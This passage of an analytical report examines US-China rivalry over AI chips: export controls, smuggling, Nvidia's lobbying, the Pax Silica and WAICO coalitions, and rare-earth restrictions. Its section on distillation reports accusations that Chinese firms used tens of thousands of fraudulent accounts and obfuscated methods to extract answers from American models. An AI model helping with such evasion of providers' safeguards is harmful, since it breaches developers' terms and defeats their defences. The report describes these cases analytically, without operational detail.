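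Some of this growth has depended on foreign technology, such as the TSMC processors and Korean memory in Huawei's leading chip of 2025. Some of Huawei's Chinese suppliers weren't on the American list, so they could still buy American machines. ChangXin, which leads China's effort to make high-bandwidth memory, could also buy them as of September 2025. The United States thus gave Chinese companies a reason to replace Nvidia while still allowing them to buy some of the equipment to do it.

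The slow progress of Chinese chips therefore doesn't refute the critics. They can reply that the machines will improve too, and that the United States will then have lost both its best customer and its leverage. Defenders of the controls can reply that China intended to get rid of foreign suppliers anyway, and that they would rather it did so later, with fewer chips in the meantime. Who is right depends largely on what China would have done without the controls.

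### What would China have done anyway?

China was trying to replace foreign chips years before the US controls of 2022. In 2014 its government said it wanted a world-leading semiconductor industry by 2030, covering every stage of production, and set up a national fund to pay for it. A year later it announced Made in China 2025, a plan to make more of its advanced products at home, from chips to aircraft.

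Electric cars suggest what might have happened to chips without American controls. Like chips, they were part of Made in China 2025, but the United States didn't try to stop China from making them. China still built up its own companies, which took much of the market from foreign ones once their cars were good enough. The Congressional Research Service says China does the same in the chip industry, limiting foreign companies' access as its own companies catch up. So Nvidia would probably have lost ground in China eventually, even without the controls. But leading chips are harder to make than cars, so that might have taken many years.

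Chinese state funding for chips was already increasing before 2022. The national fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in its second round in 2019 and 344 billion in its third in 2024. The second round was about 50% larger than the first, and the third was about two-thirds larger than the second. This suggests that spending rose a little faster after 2022, but three rounds are too few to show a trend. US restrictions may also have affected the second round, because the United States had begun to limit sales to Huawei a few months earlier.

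**Urgency** increased more clearly, though some of the change came before 2022. Until 2020 Huawei could design excellent chips and have TSMC make them, so it had little reason to help build factories in China. When the United States took that option away, Huawei developed a network of factories and suppliers that, by 2025, reached into most stages of chipmaking. This is close to the evidence the causal claim needs, because Huawei was trying to replace the service it had lost. But Huawei was responding to the 2020 rule against one company. The United States adopted that rule mainly because of fears about Huawei's telephone networks and its links to the Chinese government, before Americans in general worried about a race to AGI.

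The 2022 controls probably made the most difference to private demand for Chinese chips. China's government had wanted companies to buy Chinese chips for years, but internet companies that could get Nvidia's had good reason to ignore it, because Nvidia's chips were faster and most engineers already knew its software. After 2022, these companies couldn't count on Nvidia's supply. In 2025, for example, the US restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then allowed them again within a few months. Even executives who didn't care about national self-reliance now had reason to test Huawei's chips and rewrite software for them, in case they lost access to Nvidia's.

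Chinese chipmakers benefited because chip designs improve with use. Large customers find the faults, pay for the next design and write software that other customers can use. Huawei had trouble getting such customers for its AI chips before the controls, and American policy may have helped it get them.

US controls don't fully explain the demand in 2026, because China's own import restrictions have kept the H200 out since January of that year. China may have dared to refuse the H200 only because American controls had already pushed Huawei to offer an alternative, but the same officials had wanted such an alternative since 2014.

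The controls sped up China's move toward self-reliance, perhaps by several years. The Chinese government already wanted this, and the controls persuaded Chinese companies to want it too. This fits a security dilemma better than a self-fulfilling prophecy, because each government was protecting itself against a real dependence and neither had to believe anything false.

### Why 2025 doesn't fit a simple spiral

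In a simple arms race, each side answers the other's move with a similar one. If the race narrative always produced this pattern, American chip policy should have become steadily stricter in 2025.

The Trump administration tightened some controls and loosened others. It added 65 Chinese companies to the list of restricted buyers in March and September. In May it warned companies that Huawei's Ascend AI chips had been developed in breach of US controls, so using them could break the rules. But it also dropped the Diffusion Rule, approved H20 sales to China, and reportedly held back other controls while negotiating with China over tariffs.

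Belief in the race hadn't weakened when the White House approved sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, a month after publishing its "Winning the Race" plan in July 2025. Officials who thought America had to win disagreed about whether selling chips would help. The government also had other interests, such as revenue, Nvidia's profits and a supply of rare-earth magnets.

The dispute over magnets suggests that retaliation doesn't always make things worse. In April 2025 China restricted magnet exports in response to US tariffs, and in May the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. Each country then made one concession. Jervis's deterrence model explains this better than his spiral model. A country that can hurt its rival may be able to make that rival stop, provided both know what would end the dispute.

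The loosening is weaker evidence about whether reassurance works, because the United States didn't sell the H20 and H200 to reassure China. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. A Chinese official who heard this would have good reason to refuse the chips, just as a country that fears a blockade might refuse cheap imported food. China's refusal therefore doesn't show how it would respond to an offer meant to reduce its fear, such as a lasting promise not to cut off supplies. After the reversals of 2025, it might not believe such a promise.

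Over a longer period, the controls have still become much tighter. Morrison Foerster describes a clear but uneven trend since 2022 towards limiting the computing power Chinese companies can get. The events of 2025 are therefore evidence against the idea that each step made the next inevitable, but they don't show that the two countries have stopped responding to each other.

### Smuggling, lobbying and Congress

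Smuggling has helped drive the latest tightening of the controls. In 2023 CSIS cited an estimate by another think tank, CNAS, that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 is more than ten times as high, at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, although the two groups counted differently. A company breaks the rules only if it knows, or should know, where its goods are going, so it is hard to hold sellers responsible when their chips pass through several intermediaries.

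On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia sells its chips to computer makers, which put them into machines that they sell to data centres. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with the controls.

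Much of the hearing was about Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore that US investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. Huang said that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed wouldn't let its staff inspect boxed servers. Nvidia then stopped supplying Megaspeed. Both companies deny wrongdoing.

Nvidia has lobbied against the controls with some success. In 2025, with the White House's support, it got Congress to remove a measure called the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. Trump allowed the H200 sales after months of lobbying by Huang. Huang confirmed that Nvidia had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom a couple of months before the administration allowed the sales. The timing made senators suspicious, though it doesn't show that the money influenced the decision. In September 2026 Nvidia and its competitor AMD were again trying to remove or soften chip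 limits in the defence bill, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

At the Senate Banking Committee hearing, both sides used the AI race to support their positions. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that losing was not an option (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, who wants looser controls, agreed that America must win.

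Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, supported controls for different reasons. She said the United States needed to rein in the "unlimited development" of AI and shouldn't let China's military use American technology against it. Someone can therefore want to keep chips from China without wanting the United States to race. Some supporters still back the controls for the military reason alone, which BIS gave in 2022.

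Scott approved adding three export-control bills to the defence bill around the time of the hearing. By December 9 the House's final version included all three, and Congress was expected to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The other two are the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, and the package also covers chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML. Members of Congress had been working on the bills for months, but the scandal over Huang gave them the final push. The race narrative had already made stricter controls popular in both parties, but they had not become law the year before.

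The Blackwell ban might change little at first, since the administration hasn't been licensing those chips for China and China has been turning away even the H200. Its larger effect would be on bargaining. In 2025 Trump could loosen chip controls when he wanted something from China, but the ban would stop him from offering Blackwell chips for at least 18 months.

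## What do the two governments accuse each other of?

American and Chinese officials usually defend a new restriction by pointing to something the other country has done. Washington says that China subsidises its companies unfairly, puts civilian research to military use, steals technology and exports surveillance. Beijing says that the United States defines national security too broadly in order to hold China back. Most of these accusations are partly true, and each government also does several of the things it condemns.

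### What Ian Hogarth expected

The investor Ian Hogarth predicted much of this in *AI Nationalism*, the 2018 essay that popularised the term. He thought AI would matter so much to armies and economies that governments would support national champions, stop foreigners from buying AI companies and compete to attract researchers. He did not predict closed economies or limits on where researchers can go, though people sometimes credit him with both predictions.

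Hogarth listed nine measures that governments could take, from most to least used. Funding research came first, blocking foreign takeovers, investments and partnerships came near the end, and nationalising AI companies came last. He expected governments to use the rarer measures much more within a few years. His main example was DeepMind, the London company that Google bought for £400 million in 2014. He wondered whether the British government should have stopped the sale, or should even try to reverse it.

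He wrongly expected Washington not to bring antitrust cases against Google and Amazon, because it would want them strong against China. The US government sued Google in 2020 and Amazon in 2023.

Chinese officials speak of "self-reliance" at home and American "hegemony" abroad, while American officials speak of leadership and national security. Neither government seems to use the phrase "AI nationalism" for its own policy or its rival's, but analysts apply it to both. The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) uses it for the industrial policies of several governments. Kerry McInerney, a Cambridge researcher, applies it to American talk of an arms race in *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?* (2021).

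### What Washington accuses China of

The complaints about money and trade predate the narrative of a race to AGI. In a March 2018 report, the US Trade Representative, the government's chief trade negotiator, accused China of making foreign companies hand over technology as a condition of doing business there, backing purchases of American technology companies with state money, and hacking into company networks. In December 2024 the Trade Representative's office opened an investigation into state support for Chinese makers of older, simpler chips.

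The US also objects to what China calls military-civil fusion, a policy of getting civilian and military researchers to work together. In a May 2020 proclamation, Trump described it as a way to acquire foreign technology for China's armed forces. In its 2017 AI plan, China told the two groups to share results, so the policy's existence isn't in dispute. The Pentagon also depends on civilian companies, but American companies have more freedom to refuse than Chinese ones. Hogarth notes that Google decided in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract after more than 4,000 employees protested. Employees of a Chinese company would be unlikely to protest openly.

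On surveillance, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called China's use of AI a "chilling precedent" for individual liberty. Chinese companies have taken some of this technology abroad. In March 2018 Zimbabwe agreed to send a database of its citizens' faces to CloudWalk, a company in Guangzhou. CloudWalk could use the faces to improve its software, and Zimbabwe would get a large facial recognition system. Two years later the US government restricted sales to CloudWalk, citing the surveillance of Uyghurs in China's Xinjiang region rather than the company's exports.

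The theft charge has the best evidence, because a court has tested some of it. In January 2026 a former Google employee, Linwei Ding, became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Much of what Ding took concerned Google's own AI chips. Toner, who runs CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, also described a 2023 intrusion in which someone copied secrets from OpenAI's internal messages, but she didn't attribute it to China.

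### The dispute over distillation

In 2026 American officials and companies have complained most about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Google distills its own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Toner explains that distillation can let developers speed up or skip parts of the work, especially producing good training data, though it doesn't give them the original model's parameters.

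According to Just Security, the suspicions go back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people apparently linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI told a House committee on February 12, 2026, that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies and had found "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences.

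Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its model Claude:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills it wanted | Evidence Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics | Shared payment methods, and account data that led to particular researchers |
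| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using computers, understanding images | Account data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using software tools | Timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek, which gets the most attention in Washington, made less than 1% of the exchanges. Anthropic's claims are fairly detailed, but it didn't publish the underlying account records, so outsiders have to trust its identification of the companies.

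The numbers don't measure how much the companies gained. If each exchange produced 1,000 words, the three companies together got roughly 16 billion words, while developers train frontier models on trillions. But small sets of examples can help teach a model particular skills. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes one such case, found in a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. They published this openly, which confirms that Chinese researchers distil American models but not that Chinese companies used fake accounts.

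The US government took up the companies' complaint in April. Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, wrote of coordinated campaigns using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, TechRadar reported.

In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15. He joked that building a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

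But Anthropic first launched Fable 5 on June 9, about five weeks before K3. Five weeks is too short to build such a model from scratch, though perhaps long enough to add Fable's answers near the end of training. According to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, outside researchers said the accusation lacked evidence, and some credited Moonshot's own technical advances.

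On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency published a more detailed case. They accused six Chinese companies and listed the models each had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They said Moonshot alone had distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports. They also said that DeepSeek's famously low training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data it got through distillation. They were more careful about the Chinese government, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

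The Reuters review found Chinese government documents that encourage distillation, mainly to make AI cheaper for factories, but none that instruct companies to distil American models.

People disagree most about how much of China's AI progress distillation explains. The three agencies called it "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI, and a US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. Toner had testified in April that it was unlikely to be the main factor, and that assuming Chinese advances rest solely on theft would lead to bad policy. Toner's view seems the safest, because nobody outside these companies knows what their models would be like without American data.

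### China's reply on distillation

China's Commerce Ministry accuses the United States of wanting a "computing power monopoly" and says that some American companies have distilled Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry doesn't deny that Chinese companies distil models too, and calls distillation a common and neutral technique. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

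The ministry is right that the technique itself is legal and common. Toner describes what the Chinese companies did as a breach of contract, since American developers forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors. It might also count as taking trade secrets, but the law on that is unsettled. When American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, the regulators said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific.

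The comparison with American companies is weaker. Chinese developers often publish open-weight models under licences that allow distillation, so an American company that distils one may have permission. By contrast, Anthropic says the accounts it found were fraudulent.

China would have a better case if it pointed to how American AI companies got their training data. CyberScoop notes that these companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and news organisations whose work they used without permission. In 2025 Anthropic itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books.

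American officials also can't easily argue both that distillation is the core of Chinese AI and that China is about to take the lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". That would be true of a company that relied entirely on copying. The researchers in Shanghai similarly warned that too much distillation could stifle original work in China. Officials can still argue that distillation keeps China close enough to be dangerous.

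### What Beijing accuses the United States of

China's Foreign Ministry made most of its complaints in its reply to the November 2026 chip rule. The day after the announcement, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the United States had "repeatedly overstretched the concept of national security" and abused export controls. He called this "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it went against understandings the two sides had reached, according to Lin (2026), in *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*. He promised "necessary steps" but didn't say what they would be.

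The charge that the United States overstretches the concept of national security is hard to settle, because almost any advance in AI could eventually help an army. This makes American worries reasonable, but it also lets officials justify nearly any restriction on security grounds.

"Long-arm jurisdiction" is China's name for the use of American law against people and companies in other countries. The term fairly describes a rule under which a data centre in Malaysia may need Washington's permission to get chips made in Taiwan. China has used the same method. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need Chinese licences to export some goods made abroad if they contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended the rule a month later as part of a truce with the United States.

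Economic coercion means using trade to force another country to change its behaviour. The term fits the chip rule less well, because the United States hasn't offered to lift the rule in return for anything and wants China to have less computing power whatever China does. The 2025 dispute over magnets and chip-design software was a clearer case of coercion by both governments.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 also opposed forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development. American officials have since asked other countries to join supply chains that exclude China, and China has been gathering its own partners.

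Chinese officials also criticise the race narrative itself. In September Dario Amodei said that any slowdown by democracies should preserve their lead over China. China's Foreign Ministry condemned such talk as "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in a state-run newspaper. Xin Qiang, an expert on America at Fudan University, told the newspaper that AI governance shouldn't become a way to lock in existing advantages. A country that is behind would naturally make this argument, but it also has good reason to refuse a slowdown meant to keep it behind.

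### The same test for both

Each government has taken the kinds of measure it complains about:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies | 2022: about $52 billion for chips under the CHIPS Act | 2024: $47.5 billion for its third national chip fund |
| Takeovers | March 2018: Trump stopped Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying Qualcomm | July 2018: regulators withheld approval for Qualcomm to buy the Dutch chipmaker NXP |
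| Talent | May 2020: Trump barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with military links | 2025: the government reportedly warned AI leaders not to visit the United States |
| Data | April 2025: the Justice Department limited transfers of bulk personal data to China and five other countries | June 2017: a new law required security reviews before companies sent important data abroad |
| Market access | 2026: government bodies restricted purchases of Chinese AI models | May 2023: the government barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's chips |

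The two subsidies in the table are similar in size, but China's local governments and state banks also lend to and invest in chip companies. The United States gave some of its money to foreign companies, including TSMC, to build factories in America, while China's funds are mainly for replacing foreign suppliers. The American approach has moved closer to the Chinese one since August 2025, when the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel.

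The two governments are more alike on takeovers than they admit. In 2018 each stopped a deal worth tens of billions of dollars that involved Qualcomm, an American chip designer, and neither deal had a Chinese buyer or seller. The United States has also blocked Chinese purchases of companies in other countries, including Aixtron, a German maker of chip equipment. China has had less need to block foreign takeovers of its own companies, because it has long limited foreign ownership in sensitive industries.

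Washington was trying to keep certain Chinese researchers out, while Beijing was discouraging its own experts from leaving. The American policy may hurt the United States more than the Chinese policy hurts China, since American AI companies employ many researchers born in China.

The American data rule names six countries, while the Chinese law applies to important data sent to any country. A foreign company may therefore find the Chinese law more burdensome, but the American rule is more openly aimed at a rival.

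The two countries differ most in what ordinary people can use. Americans can download Kimi or DeepSeek at home, even if their government employer forbids it at work, while people in China can't normally use ChatGPT or Claude. That's partly because China's government controls which AI services can reach the public, and partly because the American companies don't offer them there.

The United States has much more control than China over other countries' access to hardware. China can't yet decide which chips a data centre in a third country may buy. The United States has this greater control because it holds more chokepoints in the supply chain, not because the two governments differ in principle.

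### Old stereotypes in the new rivalry

McInerney argues in her 2021 essay and in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) that American talk of an AI race draws on old fears of Asian people. One is the "Yellow Peril", the idea that people from the East threaten to overrun the West. Another dates from the 1980s, when many Americans feared Japanese technology would leave them behind. In 1982, two white car workers in Detroit beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draughtsman, to death after blaming him for job losses caused by Japanese competition.

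McInerney sees the same habits in the AI debate, where some Americans describe the rivalry with China as a clash between civilisations rather than governments. In 2023, for example, a US Air Force general suggested that American military AI would be more ethical because America was a "Judeo-Christian society". Compromise looks much harder if the conflict is about who people are rather than what their governments do.

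People also treat anyone of Chinese origin as an agent of the Chinese state. McInerney's main example is the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022 to catch economic spies. MIT Technology Review found that 88% of the people charged were of Chinese heritage. Prosecutors also gradually widened the programme from espionage to cases with any connection to China. This is stronger evidence of prejudice than the 88% figure, which could also arise if Chinese intelligence services mostly recruit people with ties to China.

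Someone can worry about China's government without believing any of this, as McInerney acknowledges. She calls concern about its use of AI for surveillance and repression "urgent and necessary". She selected relevant examples from American news and policy documents, which show that such language exists but not how common it is or how much it influences policy.

Her argument is most useful for telling accusations apart. Anthropic and the intelligence agencies accuse named companies of specific acts of distillation, so people can check or dispute the claims, which would be just as serious if the companies were French. Bessent, by contrast, said that "the Chinese" distil American models and can never get ahead. He may have meant a handful of companies, but he repeated an old stereotype of Asians as copiers. An official who believes it will probably underestimate what Chinese engineers can do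 on their own.

### From accusations to restrictions

Governments use these accusations as the official grounds for their next measures. The Trade Representative's 2018 report led to tariffs within four months, and the office's investigation into older chips led to a decision in December 2025 to impose tariffs from 2027. Trump's proclamation about military-civil fusion contained both an accusation and a restriction.

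In December 2024, a day after new American chip controls, China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States. Its Commerce Ministry complained that Washington had overstretched the idea of national security, but China also gave national security as the official reason for its own ban.

Distillation is the best example of how the process can feed itself, because American chip controls encourage it and it then becomes a reason for more controls. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to Chinese developers who are short of computing power, because they can reuse the answer to one expensive question many times. The chip controls are one cause of that shortage. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because Chinese companies need advanced chips to do it on a large scale. The effect may be small, though, since a developer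 that was behind would want to learn from better models even if it had plenty of chips.

Anthropic's argument also makes it hard to show that controls have failed, because the company can credit the controls if Chinese models fall behind and blame distillation if they keep up. One way to test the argument is to see whether Chinese progress slows if American companies manage to stop distillation. The delay to Z.AI's new model in November, which a source blamed partly on better American defences, is an early sign that it might. But the tighter chip rules arrived the same month, so it will be difficult to separate the effects of the two.

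An accusation doesn't always lead to the expected restriction. In September China threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese company on its export blacklist over distillation. The government relied on narrower measures, such as limits on its own purchases, while US companies improved their defences.

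China's threat may have helped, but there are other explanations. Trump was due to meet Xi in September and again in November. Before an earlier meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had suggested that Trump might not want to "rock the boat", according to O'Brien, a reporter for the Associated Press. Chan also said that finding forbidden distillation among the huge number of ordinary requests would be like looking for needles in a haystack, so the government may have had trouble writing a workable rule.

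## How far have supply chains been built without the other side?

Both governments want supply chains that the other can't cut off, and since December 2025 each has gathered a group of partner countries. By the autumn of 2026 the two groups together had about 60 members. Most of what these countries have signed requires little of them. The separation so far has come mainly from the US and Chinese governments' own export rules and tariffs. Neither country can yet replace what it most needs from the other.

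### What Pax Silica's members have promised

Pax Silica, Latin for "silicon peace", is a US-led coalition to secure supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. The US official in charge is Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs. On December 12, 2025, Helberg signed its founding declaration with representatives of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026).

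The *Pax Silica Declaration* is only about 500 words long, and its main verbs are "recognize", "believe", "encourage", "seek" and "intend". The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies", work together on everything from minerals to AI models, and protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". They come closest to a promise when they say they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology. The declaration does not require any country to stop buying from China, adopt an export control or spend money, and it does not bar signatories from joining other groups.

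The text doesn't name China, but its passages on "overcapacity" and "dumping" repeat the usual accusations Western governments make against China. Helberg was more explicit when he presented the initiative to reporters, saying that "winning the AI race" takes the best innovation and the most diffusion, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*.

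The coalition grew quickly in 2026. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January, and India followed in February. Bhandari (2026), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, writes that India joined sooner than expected. Ten more partners, including Germany, the Netherlands, the European Union, Kazakhstan and Panama, joined around the time of a summit in Washington in June. The coalition had 24 signatories after the summit, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

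The Dutch signature matters most for chips because ASML, which makes lithography machines, is Dutch. South Korea and Japan had already joined, so the coalition now includes the home governments of most companies at the tightest chokepoints. Taiwan, where TSMC makes its best chips, endorsed the coalition's principles in a separate statement. But Washington was negotiating export controls with the Dutch and Japanese governments years before Pax Silica, so their signatures gave Washington no new legal power.

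At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement on AI policy. It commits them to favoring pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A government that mainly wants a secure supply of magnets may therefore end up supporting the American position on AI regulation too.

On November 15, ten members went a step further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes the two kinds of asset they agreed to protect:

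- **Sensitive technologies** include goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing abilities that could give a hostile country a military advantage or "undue economic leverage".
- **Critical infrastructure** includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

These definitions cover a large part of a modern economy. The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of their national rules and proposed five working groups, on subjects from AI adoption to supply chain security. The State Department said the declaration turned shared principles into "a working partnership". The declaration may eventually lead to joint export controls, but for now it brings no new trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

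The coalition has little money so far. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that Congress had approved or the department had paid out. The department hopes private investors and sovereign wealth funds will add much more. China's third national chip fund is $47.5 billion, 190 times the planned US contribution.

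The first big project is the "Silicon Highway", a cargo verification system that would start in Panama. Companies would attach cryptographic proof of where a shipment came from, software would assess the risk, and customs officers would let trusted shipments of chips or minerals through faster. The department offered up to $50 million for it, but by mid-November Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm that anyone had won the contract.

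Such projects are also meant to reduce dangers that don't come from China. The war with Iran stopped ships from using the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks in 2026. Helberg called this a lesson in what happens when corridors, cables and ports "become the battlefield", as reported in The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

Critics have called Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, and have asked why it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean lists these complaints in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but still thinks no other group is better placed for the job. The lack of binding duties probably helped Pax Silica grow, because governments could join without giving anything up.

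### The letter telling countries to choose

*US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026), a Reuters report from August 2026, describes a draft State Department letter that would ask more of the countries that had signed the June statement on AI policy. The draft calls signing the Pax Silica Declaration "a commitment" that can't be combined with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It doesn't mention China, but a US official told Reuters that countries which also joined Beijing's framework would be shut out.

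Reuters could not find out when the department would send the letter or whether it would change the wording first, and the department refused to comment. The letter is evidence of what some American officials wanted in August, but it doesn't show that the coalition has adopted a rule of exclusive membership. Such a rule would be new, since the 2025 declaration doesn't call for one.

China's embassy in Washington replied that it opposed politicising trade and technology, and that such actions "will only stifle global AI advances". Chinese state media went further, with Qi and Yin (2026) calling the demand coercive and zero-sum in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble*. After the San Francisco Declaration, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle".

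The threat in the letter is weak by itself, because a country that Washington expelled would lose access to shared investment projects, few of which exist yet. But many of these countries also need American chips, and El-Taher (2026) points out that countries relying on American technology may face export controls. Governments reading the letter would probably think first about their chip licences.

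### What China offers

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, several months before Pax Silica. On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to set it up in Shanghai. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Another eight soon followed, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Vietnam, Iran, Brunei and Georgia were among those that signed on July 31 (Fudan University, 2026).

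WAICO has a firmer legal form than Pax Silica, because its members are founding an intergovernmental organisation with a permanent headquarters. Its aims are just as broad. According to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), they include wider access to AI and more cooperation under the principles of the UN Charter. Neither aim requires a member to stop buying from the United States. WAICO was still working out its leadership and governance when the founders signed, so it is unclear how much it will do or how far China will control it.

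The more practical part of China's offer is technology. El-Taher says China offers developing countries open-source models, training and help with infrastructure. At the Shanghai conference that followed the signing, China's planning agency published examples of AI projects in more than 20 countries and a plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security. Open-weight models suit governments that fear being cut off, because nobody can take back a model once it runs on their own computers. They are also popular. In August, Alibaba's AI became the world's most downloaded, according to a headline in the newsletter that carried Lazarus (2026), *Washington tells allies to pick a side in the AI race*.

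China may stop offering its best models this way. Martina reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of them. Under such limits, countries could keep the models they had already downloaded but would fall behind as newer ones came out. American models carry a similar risk. Kerry, a Brookings analyst, argued in July that the Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models had badly hurt its hopes of exporting American AI.

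### The rare earths China held back

China's strongest binding measures cover rare earths, a group of 17 metals. On April 4, 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, keep magnets from weakening when a motor gets hot.

China still allowed these exports, but exporters had to explain who would use the goods and for what, and officials took weeks or months to decide. The rule applied to buyers in every country, so it hurt European and Japanese manufacturers as well as American ones. By May, China's exports of rare-earth magnets were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week, and Suzuki stopped making one of its small cars in Japan. Exports recovered over the summer, after China agreed to allow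 more magnet exports in return for access to American chip-design software.

The October 2025 rules targeted AI more directly. China added five more metals to its export controls and required licenses for goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Officials would decide case by case whether to license materials for advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses.

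Most of this never took effect. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, then met Xi in South Korea on October 30. China suspended the October rules, and in return the United States suspended a new rule that had extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. But China kept the licensing system from April, so it could slow magnet exports again without a new rule.

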